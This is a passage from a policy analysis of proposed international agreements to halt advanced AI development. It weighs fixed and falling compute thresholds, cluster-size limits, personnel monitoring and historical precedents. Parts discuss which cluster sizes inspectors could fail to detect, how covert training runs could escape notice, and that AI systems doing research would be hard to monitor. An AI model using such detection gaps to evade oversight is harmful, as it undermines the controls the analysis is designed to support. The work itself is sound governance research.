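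Former staff are a harder case. Both rules cover people who *have held* a listed role. Suppose a student leaves the engineer's group a year after signing, and the group crosses the threshold a year after that. Read literally, the capability rule would then cover the student, who never worked in a group that was covered at the time and may have left the field. Limiting the rule to people who were in a group after it crossed the threshold would be fairer, but it would also exempt some people who have the relevant know-how.

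Fairness can also count against the compute rule. The rule can cover someone who once worked on a wasteful run of 10^24 FLOP and exempt a colleague who can build a better model with a tenth of the compute. If monitoring is justified by what people are able to do, exempting the more able of the two is hard to defend.

An authority could reduce the problem of notice. Scher suggests education and outreach, which he considers relatively cheap, so that high-risk researchers understand the rules, the penalties and how to report violations. He also points out that registering research plans in advance would mainly prevent accidental violations. A treaty could go further and exempt people from penalties until they had received a notice and time to respond.

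A fixed capability threshold works only if groups can tell whether it covers them. The authority could publish its estimate of C_K(t) every year and cover only groups able to carry out a run of that size. Groups could then check whether they were covered without anyone having to test a model. In practice, the authority would be enforcing a compute threshold that falls every year.

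## Who has proposed lowering the compute threshold, and by what rule?

Since at least 2023, writers who want to halt AI development have proposed a compute threshold that falls over time. They argue that better methods and data let a training run of any given size achieve more each year. They say much less about who should lower the threshold, on what evidence and how quickly. Much of the pressure on existing laws, however, is to raise their thresholds.

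All of these proposals set thresholds for models or training runs, and none applies them to personnel. We can infer that if an agreement used the same number to choose its covered personnel, every reduction would add people to the list.

### A commitment made in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed lowering the threshold over time in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and move that cap "downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient training. The article doesn't specify the initial cap, how fast to lower it, or who would decide.

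A treaty could turn this into a schedule. If C_0 is the threshold at signing and r is the factor by which it falls each year, then

C(t) = C_0 / r^t.

If the threshold started at C_0 = 10^24 FLOP and fell by a factor of r = 3 each year, it would be about 10^23 FLOP after two years. It would keep falling unless the parties agreed to stop it, so no government could block a reduction by withholding consent. But negotiators would have to choose r in advance, and central estimates of the catch-up rate g range from 2.5× to 20× a year. If r equaled g, the rule would cover the same pool of people as a fixed capability threshold.

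*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, would ban AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a Danger Threshold of 10^21. The parties would recognise that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, but the draft sets no schedule for lowering the thresholds. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and would negotiate to create an international agency that would take over adjusting both.

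The draft requires states to meet every year to review the threshold, but it doesn't require them to lower it. It doesn't say how many states must agree to a change, and if they can't agree, the threshold stays the same. A year is also a long time between reviews. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, a threshold that was right at one meeting would be ten times too high by the next.

Miotti's draft bans developing, possessing or using systems above the Moratorium Threshold. If the parties lowered that threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, some lawfully trained models would become illegal to keep. The MIRI draft restricts training runs, so lowering its threshold would affect only future training. A rule covering anyone who has worked on a large enough run could easily apply retroactively, as Miotti's ban would. Someone who left the field after working on a lawful run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be added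 to the list years later, unless the treaty judged each run by the threshold in force at the time.

The longer a halt is meant to last, the harder it is to keep the compute threshold fixed. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, it would fall about a millionfold over that period, for example from 10^27 to about 10^21 FLOP.

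### Leaving the decision to officials

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Director-General, who heads its technical body, change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. To last longer than thirty days, the change needs political approval from the Executive Council.

The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Either could veto the reduction, and the threshold would then go back up. The draft doesn't say whether the Director-General could order the same reduction again.

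The evidence would come largely from approved training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could ask for the finished models, and the draft provides for evaluating models of this size. Officials could then see whether lawful models were improving without using more compute. They would learn less about the methods of a secret project, because approved runs may use only techniques already on the official list.

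The draft allows thresholds to be raised or lowered, but it isn't designed to depend on lowering them. Scher and colleagues point out that, as the compute needed for a capability falls, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters and eventually consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict research to slow the fall in required compute, and would lower the threshold as a fallback if progress continues despite the ban.

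The same emergency power covers the size of the clusters that owners must declare. The two limits have to change together, because a lower FLOP limit does little if a training run on an undeclared cluster can exceed it in a few months.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes giving an international agency similar discretion, but with a ban that starts at a much higher limit, 10^27 FLOP. The agency could lower the limit to offset better algorithms, or raise it if it judged that safe.

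### Lowering the threshold when a model sets a record

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. The panel could lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model had needed. The paper rejects capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because they can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

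For example, the newer of the two Qwen models that Scher compared outperformed the older one with about an eleventh of the training compute. If the panel cut the threshold in the same proportion, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would drop to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. This formula is only one possibility, since the paper leaves how far to move the threshold, and which tests to use, to further research. It calls for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

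A rule like this responds to measured progress, so negotiators wouldn't have to guess g at signing. However, one unusually good score could cause a large cut, though the panel could wait for several models to confirm it. The rule also depends on somebody training an efficient model and letting the panel test it, which a group violating the treaty would not do.

| Proposal | Starting threshold for a ban | Who changes it | Timing | If nobody acts or agrees |
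|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | Not given | Not given | "Over the coming years" | Not given |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^24 FLOP | The member states, later an agency | Review at least once a year | Threshold stays |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | The technical body, subject to a veto | At once in an emergency | Emergency change lapses after 30 days |
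| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | An international agency | Not given | Threshold stays |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Not fixed | An expert panel, guided by tests | When a model sets an efficiency record | Threshold stays |

Where the outcome is clear, the threshold stays at its old level or returns to it. Only a schedule would make the lower threshold the default.

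### Measuring runs in effective compute

Another approach is to keep the legal number fixed but measure effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for efficiency. Heim and Koessler define it as the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements in methods.

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP carried out t years after signing has an effective compute of

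E = C × g^t.

Suppose the treaty sets a fixed limit, E*, in these units. The largest run that stays within it is then

C*(t) = E* / g^t.

The limit on actual FLOP therefore falls by a factor of g each year, even though the number in the treaty never changes. The compute that a fixed capability requires follows the same formula, so a fixed threshold in effective compute is a capability threshold expressed in FLOP.

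The Qwen models show how training compute and effective compute can differ. The newer model took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is below a threshold of 10^24. But it outperformed the older model, which took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so its effective compute, measured against the older model, is at least 8.6 × 10^24. That would put it well over a threshold of 10^24 in effective compute.

The adjustment can be individual or general. An individual adjustment is based on testing each finished model to work out its effective compute. This is more exact, but a developer can't know the result before training. With a general adjustment, the authority would publish one efficiency factor each year and apply it to every run. Developers could then plan ahead, but a group with poor methods would face the same limit as a group with excellent ones.

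Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in a model's development to apply it. Text-prediction scores and tests of practical abilities have the same weaknesses here as in a capability threshold. Outsiders would also need more confidential information to check effective compute than to check a raw FLOP count, and publishing the results could reveal how advanced a company's methods are.

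They still call it a highly promising subject for research. In their comparison of metrics, it needs updating less often than training compute. They suggest that a standard set of benchmarks could one day make it something like GDP per capita for AI. Companies already have the internal data to use it, for example to decide when a model has improved enough to need another round of safety tests.

An authority could also tighten a threshold by counting more of the computation behind a model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, would by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of the model a developer releases. Aguirre's even wider definition covers every computation that could have changed the model's output, including the preparation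 of its training data.

Aguirre's definition would count a large model's training compute toward the total of any smaller model distilled from it, so distillation would no longer help a developer stay under the threshold. The authority wouldn't have to lower the threshold to account for distillation, although it would need to know where the training data came from. Better algorithms would still reduce a model's total.

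### The case for raising the threshold

Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but they give several reasons to raise it:

- **Better knowledge:** regulators set cautious thresholds because they don't know which models are dangerous. If models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, it can go up.
- **Adaptation:** society may get better at handling a given capability, for example by using AI to defend against AI-assisted hacking.
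- **Burden:** cheaper computation brings more small developers under the rules, which means more work for them and for the regulator.

Efficiency gains can be an argument for raising the threshold. As methods improve, more groups can make good use of a run of a given size, so the rules cover more of them. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma for regulators, because the same progress makes smaller runs more dangerous and a low threshold more burdensome.

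They conclude that the rate of efficiency gains, g, is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall. That holds if a given capability does not become more dangerous over time. But the changes they list as relevant include the number of malicious people willing and able to use AI. If that number grew, the threshold might have to fall faster than g to keep the risk constant.

The argument from better knowledge applies to a treaty that halts AI development, since Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because they did not know where the danger begins. The argument from adaptation is weaker here, because they argue that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that defences may never be good enough, and that even where defenders can eventually win, attackers may have the advantage first.

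Being above a threshold is a greater burden for a person than for a company. A company above a regulatory threshold has to file reports, whereas a researcher above a treaty's threshold might face interviews and employment tracking for years. This is a reason to be more cautious about lowering the threshold for people than about lowering the limit on training runs, and an agreement could use different numbers for the two.

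Advising the EU, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommend raising the AI Act's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by August 2026 ranged from a few dozen to about 2,000, and they doubted that the authorities could assess so many. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, which doesn't represent the Commission's position.

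They would review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Since training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for compute to double. They also want regulators to publish an expected range for future thresholds, because a developer may spend two to six months on a training run and needs to know the rules before starting.

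Erben and colleagues take nearly the opposite position from Yudkowsky on lowering the threshold. They expect capabilities to spread to smaller training runs and want regulators to try other tools first, lowering the threshold only as a "last resort". They worry, among other things, that a lower threshold would cover many old models. Regulators might then have to add a condition about when a developer built the model, which would complicate the rules.

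Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. Erben and colleagues ask whether a threshold should give regulators an early look at the newest models or cover every model with a particular capability. They favour the first aim, which calls for a threshold that rises with the frontier, and acknowledge that the second would require a falling one. A treaty meant to keep everyone below a dangerous capability has the second aim, so their recommendation for Europe is not evidence that such a treaty should raise its threshold. Their concern about capacity still applies, because inspectors can interview only a limited number of people.

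### Powers to revise thresholds in law

Several governments' rules allow them to revise their compute thresholds, but none appears to have used such a power to change one by December 2026. The clearest power is in the European Union's AI Act, which says the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes a detail of a law without sending the whole law back through Parliament.

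The act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could justify changing the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the inclusion of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation makes a threshold more burdensome but does not make a model at that threshold more dangerous. More efficient hardware is a possible reason to raise the threshold rather than lower it.

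The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the EU's AI Act to simplify how authorities apply it, but left the compute threshold unchanged. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official online version of the article that sets the threshold, marks changes made by the Omnibus and shows none. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026 and appears not to have changed since.

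Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The threshold dates from 2023, and many models are about to pass it, which is an argument for raising it. Limited staffing is another. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers, or roughly one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

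American rules have been less durable. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, but the threshold of 10^26 operations for general-purpose models had not changed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued that month, set the same threshold for deciding which closed models' parameters needed an export licence. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

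In comments on a draft of California's report on frontier AI, LawAI agreed that numerical thresholds would need updating and warned that a training-compute threshold could become obsolete as computing and algorithms grew more efficient. SB 53 addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change definitions such as "frontier model". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so changing the 10^26 figure would take a new act of the Legislature.

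## Can a falling compute threshold be made to work?

A compute threshold that falls as fast as the catch-up rate, g, draws its covered workers from the same pool as a fixed capability threshold. If the threshold starts at C_0 and falls by a factor of r each year, the pool after t years is

N(C_0 / r^t, t).

When r equals g, this expression is the same as the one for the capability rule, so the list gets just as long. Lowering the threshold restores the protection lost to better methods, but without the short list that made a compute threshold attractive.

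A treaty could also lower the threshold by a factor of r each year, with r smaller than g. After t years, a run just under the threshold can match one that took C_0 × (g/r)^t FLOP at signing, so a slower fall covers fewer people but lets uncovered models be more capable. The table shows the results after three years if g is 10×. As in the earlier illustration, it assumes that 5,000 people are covered at signing, that this number doubles with each tenfold cut in the threshold, and that groups' compute doesn't grow.

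| Threshold falls each year by | Threshold after three years | People in the pool | What an uncovered run can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10^24 FLOP | 5,000 | Any model that existed at signing |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 13,000 | A run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP at signing |
| 10× | 10^21 FLOP | 40,000 | A run of 10^24 FLOP at signing |

### How soon the threshold reaches small clusters

A threshold that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of g each year reaches 10^22 after 4.2 years if g is 3, two years if it is 10, and a year and a half if it is 20. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and a cluster of 16 could reach the lowered threshold quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP and about a week to perform 10^22. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit,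 and run at half their rated speed. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would take about 73 days.

The 16-chip limit is useful mainly because a cluster that size would take two years to reach the threshold. MIRI notes that a training run that long would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. If the threshold falls and the cluster limit doesn't, the run gets shorter and this protection disappears. To keep it, the parties would have to cut the cluster limit at the same rate.

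| Years after signing | Time for 16 H100s to reach the threshold (g = 3×) | Cluster that would need two years (g = 3×) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the threshold (g = 10×) | Cluster that would need two years (g = 10×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 H100s | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 8 months | 5 H100s | 73 days | 1.6 H100s |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s | 7 days | 0.16 of an H100 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 | 18 hours | 0.016 of an H100 |

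The permitted cluster shrinks to a single H100 after two and a half years if g is 3×, about 14 months if it is 10×, and 11 months if it is 20×. After that, the limit would fall below one H100 and cover hardware in ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think nobody should try to monitor.

### What inspectors can find

Detection gets harder well before that point. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and many are already public knowledge. Intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, governments would depend on domestic authorities, who can require owners to report their chips, check sales records and interview technicians who build data centres. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 chips and expect the search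 to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

At the speed the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, its opening threshold, in a little over a day. It would take 1,000 H100s 12 days and 100 about four months, so clusters that inspectors might miss could reach even this threshold. At 10^22 FLOP, 100 chips need only about a day. Each cut to the threshold adds smaller sites to the search, which are more numerous, use less power, cost less and employ fewer people who might report a violation. Each cut also shortens the time in which anyone could notice a prohibited run.

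A rule about people depends on the same information. The authority finds covered workers by identifying a run and then the organisation behind it, so it can't find the workers behind a run it doesn't know about. As the threshold fell, a larger share of the list would be people whose employers had declared them. These are mostly people who obey the rules, though interviewing them is still worthwhile because they may know of others who don't. But a longer list wouldn't mean the authority was finding a larger share of violators.

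### Choosing the wrong rate

*The Closing Window* gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for g. Across that range, a threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP should be between about 10^23 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP after two years.

Lowering the threshold too slowly does a different kind of harm from lowering it too quickly. Suppose the threshold falls 3× a year while g is really 10×. After two years, uncovered groups can match a run that took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at signing, eleven times the level the negotiators chose. If the threshold instead falls 10× a year while g is 3×, it ends up eleven times lower than it needs to be after two years, and the list is about twice as long as it should be (again assuming that the pool doubles for each tenfold cut). The authority can shorten a list, but *The Closing Window* classes the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because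 nobody can verify that every copy has gone. This is a reason to err towards lowering the limit on training runs too quickly. The argument is weaker for a list of people, because excess caution means years of monitoring for thousands who pose little risk.

Progress also comes in jumps that a steady schedule can't follow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. After a jump of that size, a threshold falling 3× a year would need almost 22 months to catch up, even if nothing else improved.

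Measuring g would probably become harder under a halt, because current estimates depend on companies steadily releasing new models. Monitored runs limited to approved techniques might barely improve even if a hidden group were making rapid progress. Officials relying on the models they could test might then conclude that g was close to 1 and stop lowering the threshold.

### Would governments keep lowering it?

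If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a cut that arrives d years late leaves the threshold too high by a factor of g^d. At 10× a year, a six-month delay makes it about three times too high. Compliance also takes time. The draft gives countries 120 days after it enters into force to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. If each cut in the cluster limit came with a similar grace period, the compute needed would halve again before owners finished moving their chips.

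Governments have accepted deep cuts when they knew the final number. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and to the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. A threshold tied to g would instead commit governments to limits whose severity depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. A government that would accept 10^24 FLOP might refuse to sign if it couldn't tell whether the figure would be 10^23 or 10^20 a few years later. Lower cluster limits would also cover more military and intelligence computers, whose owners, Scher and colleagues expect, may not want any monitoring at all.

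No international agreement has lowered a compute threshold, so evidence on whether governments would keep lowering one has to come from other numerical limits.

**Computer exports.** The United States long required a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. It set the speed limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the President had revised the limit seven times since 1993 and that it had risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years. That is about 2.4× a year, close to the lower estimates of g, so a government can change a computing limit at roughly the necessary speed, although this limit was raised rather than lowered.

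The limit rose faster towards the end. It was 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, according to an earlier GAO report, and by January 2002 the President had announced 190,000. The last increase, from 85,000, began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The law required the President to justify each change by examining whether foreign companies sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The justification named ten companies expected to be selling computers of this speed by early 2002. When GAO checked in May, only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. GAO also found little analysis of military uses and no adequate assessment of the effect on security. The Commerce Department replied that the review had been thorough. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but maintained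 that the controls no longer worked, because buyers could link smaller computers together.

The same pressures would apply to a falling compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit affects more ordinary customers each year, and a falling one affects them sooner. The American case differs in that companies feared losing sales to foreign rivals, whereas a global treaty would bind those rivals too. But it still shows that a legal duty to justify each change is a weak safeguard when industry and the executive both want the change.

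These changes were slow to take effect even though industry welcomed them. A higher notification limit published in the Federal Register (1999) could not take effect until about 180 days after the President reported to Congress. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, describes another waiting period that delayed part of the August 2000 increase. In December 2003, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the United States put into effect a revision that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, had made a year earlier.

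American rules on synthetic DNA are a closer parallel because they included a date for tightening. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and a shorter minimum length means they check more orders. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government web page, the White House made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal funding for life-science research. The minimum was at first 200 nucleotides, the units that make up a DNA sequence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives 13 October 2026 as the date for companies to start screening in stretches of 50.

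In May 2025, before that date, an executive order led agencies to revise or replace the framework. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. The policy covers sequences of 50 nucleotides or more, but it will not be in full force until October 2027, a year after the original date. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the policy relies less on suppliers vouching for themselves, because a federal agency will verify the screening systems.

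The new administration therefore kept the lower number but not its date, which is mildly encouraging for a schedule written in advance. However, the number fell only once, by a factor of four, to a figure that everyone knew from the start. A compute threshold tracking a g of 10× would fall that far in about seven months. If it were lowered 15 months late, it would be about 18 times too high, or about 4 times too high at a g of 3×. The screening rule also applies only to people who take federal research money, and NTI points out that a later administration can revise it.

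**Nuclear tests.** The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect, as Scher and colleagues note. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. Arms-control advocates later suggested lowering the cap in steps, but the two governments never did. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force.

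These cases suggest that governments are unlikely to accept a threshold that falls indefinitely but might accept a short series of agreed cuts. A treaty could, for example, fix two tenfold cuts in advance and set 10^22 FLOP as a floor, so governments would know when they signed how low the threshold could go. But the floor would stop matching the original capability after about four years if g is 3×, or two years if g is 10×, and protection would then erode as it does under a fixed threshold.

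### Hobbyists and universities

A floor would also protect people whom inspectors have no reason to monitor. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP for the start of monitoring partly so that hobbyists and ordinary users wouldn't cross it by accident. If both of the draft's main limits fell by the same factor, the Monitored Threshold would be at 10^20 FLOP by the time the ban reached 10^22. At the speed and price of Karpathy's GPT-2 run in January 2026, a run of 10^20 FLOP takes seven hours on one eight-chip machine and costs about $170. The draft's present rules for monitored runs would then require inspectors to approve it.

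The lower cluster limit would affect university groups first, since MIRI compares a 16-chip cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. Under the draft, owners of small clusters may already have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, because many people already rent computing this way. That seems fair for hardware but is less persuasive for people, because moving chips elsewhere doesn't take a student off the list. Students also come and go every year, so if the rule covers former members, a laboratory with ten places could add dozens of names over a decade.

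The draft lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions could spare many researchers. But as the threshold falls, more ordinary work depends on an official's permission, and it becomes harder for people to tell from the published number whether the treaty affects them.

### Is the 16-chip limit already too strict?

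One critic, commenting online on MIRI's plan, thinks the cluster limit is too low even at the start. The largest training run to date used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and didn't cause a catastrophe. By the critic's calculation, sixteen H100s would take almost 2,000 years to repeat it. The limit could be 64 H100s if the aim is for an unmonitored cluster to need about 50 years to match the best current models, assuming methods improve tenfold.

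According to the reply in defence of the draft, the two sides start from different totals, and 8-bit training would halve the critic's times. The draft tries to keep unmonitored clusters from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less than the critic's figure. MIRI has explained elsewhere that it wants the lower total because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI hopes that the danger begins above the best existing models, but doesn't know how far above.

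The weakest part of the objection is its assumption that methods would improve only tenfold over 50 years, when the central estimate for g is tenfold in one year. At tenfold a year, the choice between 16 and 64 chips hardly matters. The smaller cluster can match a given model once methods have improved fourfold beyond what the larger one needs, which takes seven months if g is 10×, 15 months if it is 3×, and two years if it is 2×. The critic would have a much better case if g fell close to 1, because clusters of either size would then stay far behind existing models for decades, and the stricter limit would add burdens for little gain.

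Scher and colleagues say the technical body might need to cut the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, but they chose 16 partly because limits get harder to enforce as they get lower.

### Slowing the catch-up rate

Since a falling threshold soon reaches hardware that nobody can monitor, the alternative is to make g smaller by restricting research. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for doing so: steady progress in methods, jumps that come without warning, and the chance that a different approach to AI will need far less compute. Their draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the design of better AI chips. It would not restrict research on specific applications, such as drug discovery. They suggest governments begin with funding and publication, because most researchers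 want a legal job and a good reputation.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a co-author of the draft agreement, tested whether limits on chips alone would have the same effect. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or in the earlier models they were based on. For each one, he added up the compute used to train the models in the original paper's experiments and recorded the total speed of the hardware. Here are five of the innovations, with the speed converted to H100-equivalents.

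| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into reusable pieces | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.02 of an H100 |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.09 of an H100 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.15 of an H100 |
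| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | Negligible | 51 H100s |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a costly step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.6 H100s |

Capping each researcher's hardware at 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of FLOP because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, which can be shown without a full training run. Some of these, like ZeRO, still need many chips for a short test. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

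Counting innovations treats a minor refinement as equal to a breakthrough, but weighting them by importance wouldn't necessarily help the case for caps. The switch to the Transformer accounts for much of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The Transformer's inventors used hardware with less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100, and their experiments took about as much compute as Karpathy's $73 run.

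The study has limitations that could skew its result in either direction. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that a method still works in large runs. It also excludes post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These omissions could make innovation appear to need less compute than it does. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so the study could also overstate how much they need.

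Innovations were also requiring more compute. Barnett found that, among those that needed significant compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1×. If those trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap at the draft's level could then slow research considerably. But part of the trend may simply reflect how much hardware laboratories had, and researchers under a cap would have a strong incentive to reverse it.

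Chip limits therefore leave a large gap for legal restrictions to fill. Scher's informal estimate that a ban would leave 1% to 10% of the earlier research effort doesn't cover the effect on g, which depends on how progress responds to effort. If a share e of the effort remains, a simple model of the new rate is

g_new = g^(e^b),

where b is 1 if progress is proportional to effort and 0.5 if it follows the square root. The second case allows for researchers getting in each other's way or pursuing the same ideas, so that losing most of them costs less than their number suggests. The table starts from a g of 10×.

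| Effort that remains | New g if progress is proportional | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | New g if progress follows the square root | Years from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10× | 2 | 10× | 2 |
| 10% | 1.26× | 20 | 2.1× | 6.3 |
| 1% | 1.02× | 200 | 1.26× | 20 |

Even the least favourable of these reductions would make a falling threshold far more practical. At 2.1× a year, the threshold would need a tenfold cut about every three years, which would leave time to measure progress, negotiate and move chips. At 1.26×, it would need one every ten years. A list of covered workers would also grow slowly enough for an authority to keep it accurate.

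The model is optimistic in several ways. Groups that are behind could keep catching up for a while with existing methods and open models. Criminal law wouldn't deter a government's own secret programme. Scher expects independent researchers who defy a ban to make progress slowly, if at all, but allows that they might succeed through an entirely new approach. One such success could undo years of restraint. The restrictions would also be hard to verify, because so much research needs only small clusters.

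Automating AI research is the largest threat to the estimate, which concerns human researchers. People weigh a prison sentence against their curiosity or pay, and a ban doesn't deter an AI system in that way. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. They are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they can run on consumer hardware. Monitoring them would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would also have to check what chips are being used for after training has finished, which is harder than stopping large training runs.

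## Are there better ways to define who is covered?

Compute thresholds and capability thresholds both select people indirectly, by the size of a training run that their group has done or could do. Negotiators could instead look at what a person has worked on or who employs them. They could also keep a compute threshold but rely on it less, either by adding a second test for individuals or by imposing only light duties on the people it covers.

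### A list based on work history

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, uses work history to decide who is covered. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers who used to work on restricted topics and with those "presently working in adjacent areas". Inspectors would also monitor both groups' employment. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could watch for misconduct. Auditors from the two countries would work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research.

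A list like this needs no FLOP count or estimate of the catch-up rate, g. It includes people whom a compute threshold would miss, such as a researcher who made training more efficient while using only eight chips. It leaves out people with no relevant record, such as a student who takes up the subject after the treaty is signed.

Former researchers stay on the list, but few people should join them, because the draft prohibits most of the work that would qualify. People doing "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, would still be added. If 10,000 people had worked on restricted topics at signing and 2% of those remaining retired or died each year, about 8,200 would be left after ten years. People in adjacent areas are on the list only while they work there, so ordinary turnover doesn't lengthen it.

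The draft doesn't define "adjacent", however. It permits research on medical diagnosis, for example, but a team training a diagnostic model may use many of the same methods as a team training a chatbot. If a narrow reading covered 20,000 people and a broad one 60,000, the choice would change the list over twenty times as much as a decade of retirements. The technical body can also redefine restricted research, which could put people on the list even if their work hadn't changed. They would at least hear about it, because each country's agency has to explain the categories to researchers in adjacent areas.

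The list also becomes outdated, because new people can learn know-how from before signing through old papers and public models. If the halt works, that know-how stays valuable for years because nobody is publishing anything better. The draft bans teaching prohibited research, which should slow new learners down, but it can't withdraw what is already public.

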